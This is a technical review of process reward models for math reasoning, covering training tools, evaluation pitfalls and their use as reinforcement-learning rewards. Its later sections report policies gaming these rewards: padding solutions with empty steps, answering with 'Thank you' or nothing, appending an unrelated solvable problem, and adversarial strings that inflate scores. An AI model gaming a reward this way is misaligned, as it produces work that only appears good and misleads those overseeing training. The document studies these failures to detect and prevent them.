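In an older release of OpenRLHF, the relevant script is `examples/scripts/train_prm_mistral.sh`, according to a copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms. OpenRLHF also published a trained model called *Mistral-7b-PRM-Math-Shepherd*. Judging by the names, the script appears to fine-tune Mistral 7B on the Math-Shepherd data, probably with the "ки" marker and the "+" and "-" tokens that the data was made for. Those settings are worth confirming in the script before a long run.

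Smaller projects fill some of the gap. OpenR has training scripts for Llama and Qwen models and uses PRM800K, Math-Shepherd and its own dataset. ModalMinds' *MM-PRM* is an open version of OmegaPRM with training code. It generated more than a million step labels from about 10,000 school mathematics problems. PRIME (2025) has code for implicit PRMs, which learn from whole-solution labels and derive step rewards from them. For a new text-only project, the "+" and "-" design is probably the safest choice, because it will keep working in any library that can fine-tune a language model.

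A trained PRM doesn't work directly with TRL's reinforcement learning trainers. The release notes' examples for GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, use a reward function that returns one number per solution. Mintlify's *Reward Trainer*, an unofficial guide, shows how to pass a trained reward model to the GRPO trainer by name, but that model is an ORM. To use a PRM, a developer can write a function that runs it and combines the step scores into one number, but training then no longer rewards each step separately. Custom reward functions in OpenRLHF also return one reward per solution.

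### Why accuracy misleads

PRMTrainer reports accuracy by default, but accuracy can be high even if the PRM is useless. Suppose a test set has 100 solutions of ten steps each. Sixty are fully correct, and the other 40 go wrong at step six, so the developer deletes steps seven to ten from those 40. That leaves 800 correct steps and 40 wrong ones. A model that labels every step correct is 95% accurate but never finds an error. Deleting the later steps makes the imbalance worse, because most of them would have had negative labels.

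The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd labels accepted 95.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench but located the error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones, giving an F1 of 7.7. A developer should therefore look at the two rates separately, during training as well as at the end.

### Why best-of-N isn't enough

A different weakness of best-of-N is that a model can do well on it without judging steps. The table shows results from Zhang and colleagues for several open reward models. The last column shows how often each model located the error in the 259 Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench that reach the right answer through a faulty step.

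| Model | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | Errors found despite a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2% | 31.5 | 14.7% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 64.9% | 26.6 | 10.8% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8% | 42.1 | 13.1% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 62.0% | 31.3 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.9% | 56.5 | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 73.5 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 78.3 | 64.5% |
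| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 68.9% | 38.9 | not reported |

The model trained on PRM800K scores more than twice as high as the RLHFlow model on ProcessBench, but the two tie on best-of-8. The 72B ORM is within half a point of the 72B PRM on best-of-8 and about 39 points behind it on ProcessBench. To test the ORM on steps, the team gave it each solution cut off after every step in turn. Anyone who only wants to pick right answers could reasonably use the ORM.

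Zhang and colleagues also checked which step in a solution each PRM scores lowest. Four of the open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, scored the final step lowest in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so these models were partly working as ORMs. The two released Qwen PRMs scored the final step lowest much less often.

The team attributes this pattern to developers tuning PRMs to do well on best-of-N, but rollout labels could produce it without any tuning. In a wrong solution, the chance of recovering tends to shrink with each step and reaches zero once the wrong answer is stated, so a PRM that has learned these labels well should give its lowest score at that step.

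This also affects how to run the test. For PRMs trained on rollout labels, ranking solutions by the last step's score worked clearly better than using the product or minimum of the step scores. The product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. A score that predicts eventual success already reflects the whole solution, so multiplying several such scores counts the same evidence repeatedly. Most published best-of-N comparisons use one rule for every model, which can disadvantage some of them.

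### Step benchmarks and current scores

ProcessBench avoids these problems because a PRM has to find the error itself, even when the final answer is right. The scores in the table are from January 2025, so they are a baseline for new PRMs, not a current ranking. o1-mini, prompted as a judge, already scored higher than every PRM in the comparison.

ProcessBench doesn't record what type of error a PRM missed, but PRMBench, another benchmark from 2025, sorts its test cases by type, such as redundant steps, circular reasoning and missing conditions. Testing on PRMBench would therefore reveal if a PRM catches arithmetic slips but accepts circular arguments. A language model inserted PRMBench's errors into correct solutions, so they may differ from the mistakes a policy makes by itself.

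A good score on either benchmark may not carry over to a newer policy, as the 72B Qwen PRM's much lower score on *Hard2Verify* suggests. Before using a PRM in training, a developer should have people mark the first error in a sample of the policy's own solutions. The sample can't be tiny, because a measured detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 faulty solutions and about 7 with 200.

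## Using the model as a reward in reinforcement learning

In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy writes solutions to a batch of problems, a reward function scores them, and an update adjusts the policy. To use a PRM as the reward function, a developer usually puts each step's score on the last token of that step and gives all other tokens a reward of 0. The training code then computes a return for each step t, normally the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the solution:

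Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is often 1, so later rewards count in full. The advantage is the return minus a baseline, which is roughly the policy's average return. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. PPO, the algorithm in the earlier studies, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO and RLOO instead estimate it from the policy's other solutions to the same problem. Most setups also penalize the policy for moving too far from the model it started as.

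A reward based only on the final answer penalizes every step of a wrong solution equally, including the correct steps. Step scores could focus the penalty on the actual mistake. Early results were encouraging. *Math-Shepherd* used its PRM with PPO to train Mistral-7B, raising accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%. LLaMA2-7B also gained more from the PRM than from the ORM. The paper didn't test the simplest alternative, rewarding the policy directly for a correct final answer, so it only shows that the PRM was a better reward than an ORM.

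### Why summed rewards encourage padding

Suppose the reward is the sum of the step scores, and a policy can solve a problem in three steps that score 0.95 each or in ten steps that score 0.9 each. The short solution gets a reward of 2.85 and the long one gets 9, so the policy learns to add unnecessary steps. If all scores are positive, even a bad step raises the total. Using the lowest step score as the reward instead removes this incentive, because the short solution then gets 0.95 and the long one 0.9.

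In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on a reward of 5 for a correct final answer plus the sum of the step scores. The policy learned to raise its reward by padding its solutions with unnecessary steps. In one example, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9, and then continued with single-word steps. "Ready" scored only 0.12 and "nothing" 0.13, but the return still reached 146, so the 5 points for a correct answer were a very small part of what the policy could earn.

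The paper tests two remedies. Clipping replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0), so a step gets a negative reward if it scores below the threshold η and zero otherwise. Differencing, which the paper calls Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and drops the last step. The differences sum to the first step's score, however long the solution is. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

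| Reward | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Checked final answer only | 30.6% |
| Checked answer + ORM score | 30.6% |
| Checked answer + summed PRM scores | 11.2% |
| Checked answer + clipped PRM scores | 30.3% |
| Checked answer + differenced PRM scores | 30.7% |
| Checked answer + both remedies | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure comes from the first of five passes over the data because the policy got worse later. Clipping and differencing clearly stop the damage, but together they add less than a point to the result of rewarding the checked answer alone. They also rely on that answer reward. Clipping caps each step's reward at 0, so without the answer reward the policy's safest choice would be to write nothing.

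### Minimum-based credit assignment

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, changed the return itself. Their method, PURE, finds the worst step w in a solution of n steps and sets

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 if t > w.

The worst step and every step before it get the lowest score, while later steps get no credit or blame. In the invented example below, the second step is wrong and gets a negative score, as wrong steps do from the PRM in the paper.

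| Step | PRM score | Summed return | PURE return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| 2 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Summing gives the wrong step a positive return because a good step follows it. PURE doesn't, although it also blames the correct first step.

The implementation keeps the usual sum but first changes each reward to

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

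With the temperature T at 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score, so the sum is close to the minimum. Only the rewards change, but the trainer must accept a reward for each step, and the standard reward functions in TRL and OpenRLHF don't allow this.

With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average benchmark score was about 30%, down from 39.5% at the start. The policy had learned to plan solutions without calculating anything, because planning steps scored higher than attempts to calculate. With PURE, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is for runs in which a tenth of the training problems also had a reward for the correct final answer.

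| Starting model | Before training | Checked answers only | PRM only | PRM + 10% checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The runs with a PRM also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the MATH accuracy of the runs rewarded with checked answers. Most of the lead of the model that averaged 53.3% comes from AMC23, a small benchmark on which it scored 82.5% and the other two trained versions scored 60%. Without AMC23, all three versions average between 45% and 46%. For the other two starting models, the lead over checked answers is still about 3.5 points without AMC23. All the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any later collapse.

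### Why the minimum encourages empty answers

When a solution's reward is the lowest of its step scores, each additional step is another chance of a low score, so a policy can get a high reward by writing one harmless step and stopping. All of Cheng and colleagues' runs with only PRM rewards eventually ran into reward hacking. In the run they describe, it began at training step 270, when the PRM reward kept rising while the accuracy of the final answers fell sharply. The policy was writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A PRM that reads from left to right scores such a step without any information about whether a solution will follow.

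Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, got a similar result with a stronger PRM. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school competition, using only PRM scores as the reward. When the reward was the minimum score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, it reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy's whole answer to every problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

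The same Qwen PRM had resisted a different attack, in which the team searched for strings of tokens that raise the scores of wrong solutions. No string worked on it, but a 100-token string raised the average score given by Skywork's 1.5B PRM from 0.24 to 0.95. Resisting this kind of attack evidently doesn't make a PRM safe to train against.

Skywork's PRM failed in another way when the team used it for training. It estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used the last step's score as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%, and the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure the role of style, the team had a language model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On AIME 2025 problems, the PRM's average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after rephrasing. Style therefore accounts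 for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

The abstract combines the two runs when it reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. The 43% figure applies only to Skywork's PRM. The low accuracy is unsurprising because a 1.5B policy could solve very few AIME problems. The important finding is that the rewards rose so far without a matching rise in accuracy.

### How the labels affect the hacking

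Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, compared two PRMs, both trained from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the solutions in PRM800K. The supervised one, sPRM, was trained on the human labels. The other, uPRM, was trained without labels to pick the error positions that were most plausible under the original language model when it processed many solutions together. The team then used each PRM to train three policies with PURE's code, with three runs per setup.

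| Policy | sPRM as the only reward | uPRM as the only reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacking from about iteration 30 | Hacking from about iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacking before iteration 50 | None in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacking after several hundred iterations | None in 532 iterations |

After the collapse, policies trained with sPRM wrote empty or nearly empty answers, which still earned about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B trained with uPRM wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For an equation with an absolute value, for example, it listed the two possible cases without solving either and scored 0.99.

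To find the cause, the team trained a third PRM in the ordinary supervised way but on labels generated by uPRM. This time the policy put its entire solution into one giant step. The empty answers had disappeared although the training method was the same as for sPRM, which suggests that the labels largely determine which errors a policy can exploit. (Label noise is one source of such errors, but these labels came from people.)

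uPRM was also a useful reward while it lasted. Across three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% with uPRM and 43.2% with checked answers. Yet uPRM's average ProcessBench F1 is only about 48, well below the 56.5 of the Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K. A developer choosing a PRM for reinforcement learning can't rely on ProcessBench alone.

### Format rules and checked answers

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a PRM that writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, followed by a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and at first used only the final verdict as the reward. The policy learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated one it could solve. The PRM approved the solution to the added problem, so rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps while accuracy fell to nearly zero. Other PRMs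 may be vulnerable to the same exploit, since Tiwari and colleagues found that deleting the problem lowered the Qwen PRM's scores by only 0.07 on average.

A format rule solved this. A solution got a reward only if it had exactly one marked answer section and one boxed answer, with nothing after the answer. But rewards based on individual steps created new loopholes:

- One version gave 40% of the reward for the share of steps marked correct. The policy split simple arithmetic into tiny steps, and a problem that had taken 19 steps early in training took 39 later. If one step is wrong, this raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39.
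- Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy then put everything into a single step to get the full reward at once.

With the format rule and only the PRM's final verdict as the reward, the policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers. This is one of the better results for a PRM, but it isn't evidence for separate step rewards, because each solution received a single reward. The comparison also favors the PRM, a 14B model trained on the judgments of a 32B model, while the baseline used only the answers.

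Adding checked answers to the reward is a more general remedy, but the evidence conflicts on whether a small share is enough. Cheng and colleagues got stable training with checked answers for 10% of the problems. When Gadetsky and colleagues did the same with sPRM, all three policies still collapsed, and the 1.5B policy collapsed earlier than it had without checked answers. A correct answer was worth 1 point, so checking 10% of the problems could add at most 0.1 points per problem on average, while sPRM scored an empty answer at about 0.65 every time. Checking more problems or giving correct answers more weight might work better, but Gadetsky and colleagues didn't test either.

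A stricter option is to give the step reward only when the solution succeeds. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for code generation, Posterior-GRPO, in which the process reward depends on the result of running the code. An empty answer would then get no reward, but the developer needs a test for every problem.

### Updating the reward model during training

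A fixed PRM also becomes less reliable as the policy's solutions drift away from those it was trained on. PRIME's answer is to keep training its reward model, an implicit PRM, on the policy's latest solutions. The developer starts with two copies of a language model, trains one and freezes the other. The reward for token yₜ is

r(yₜ) = β log [π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)],

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and frozen copies give the token after the same preceding text, and β is a scaling constant. If the trained copy gives it a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy 0.3, the reward is β log 2, or 0.69β. Training adds up the rewards over the whole solution, converts the total to a probability and compares it with the checked result. A step's reward is the sum over its tokens.

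In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the PRIME model averaged 48.9%, against 48.3% for their own run with checked answers only. The 0.6-point difference doesn't suggest a large benefit, although the two models had different training data.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different Gao) questions whether these step rewards mean much, because training constrains only their total. If a correct solution needs a total of 3, step rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit as well as 0, 0 and 3. The reward model can therefore give credit to formatting or other features that merely tend to accompany correct answers.

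Their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) applies the label at every token. It averages the log-ratios up to token t,

v(t) = (β/t) × Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ log [π(yᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ)],

and trains this average to be above a margin m throughout correct solutions and below −m throughout incorrect ones. With Qwen3-0.6B, the ProcessBench F1 rose from 25.4 for an ordinary implicit PRM to 39.1. Policies trained with IPVRM and GRPO averaged 16.3%, compared with 14.0% for an implicit reward model trained on pairs of better and worse solutions.

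A correct first step gets a negative label whenever the solution fails later. Over many solutions, these labels reflect the policy's chance of success from that point, so IPVRM has the same limitation as rollout labels in that it measures this chance rather than whether the step is correct. The chance of success changes as the policy improves, which is another reason to keep updating the model. PRIME and IPVRM also need checked answers throughout training, so they can't be used where no answers are available.

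### DeepSeek-R1's objections and the results since

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1. It gave three reasons. First, general reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps. Second, automatic step labels may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, a PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes resources and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking solutions, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

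The later experiments largely support DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking. Its objection about labels looks weaker, since ScalePRM and uPRM beat rewards based on checked answers in some tests without using human step labels. Retraining can also take fairly little compute at small scale, as uPRM took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs. The difficulty of defining steps remains, because these experiments all use mathematics and several enforce a step format. For example, Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned their policy on 113,000 solutions in the required format.

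Where a program can check answers, those checks are still the sensible default reward in 2026, possibly with a PRM added. The reported gains over checked answers alone are mostly between one and five points, for policies of at most 7B parameters. Today's leading models already solve most of these benchmark problems, and these experiments don't show whether a PRM would help train models as large as those. The potential benefit is greater for problems without checkable answers, such as proofs, but reward hacking is also harder to detect there.

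### What to log during training

The failures above usually appear in a few simple measurements before anyone reads a solution.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps per solution | A steady rise, or a fall to one or none | The rise from 19 to 39 steps in ScalePRM |
| Length in tokens | A sudden drop, or more solutions hitting the length limit | The drop when policies trained with sPRM began writing empty answers |
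| Repetition | Repetitive solutions that count as correct | A PURE run that collapsed at step 365 |
| PRM reward and checked accuracy | Reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls | PURE with only PRM rewards, from step 270 |

The last comparison is the most informative, and it doesn't require using checked answers as a reward. Cheng and colleagues logged accuracy in their PRM-only runs without training on it. A developer working on problems without known answers can add some with known answers to measure accuracy.

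Even checking final answers doesn't prevent every collapse. The run that failed at step 365 combined checked answers with doubled PRM rewards. Long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers first appeared at step 361, and the policy broke down within five updates. Giving such solutions no reward for their correct answers didn't help much, because the policy began to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition measure couldn't detect.

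Because hacking can happen this fast, training runs need logging at every update and frequent checkpoints. PURE's code saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, and one of Gadetsky and colleagues' runs collapsed before step 50. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also counts correct answers reached through wrong reasoning as reward hacking. None of the measurements in the table would reliably detect that, so someone still has to read a sample of the policy's highest-scoring solutions.
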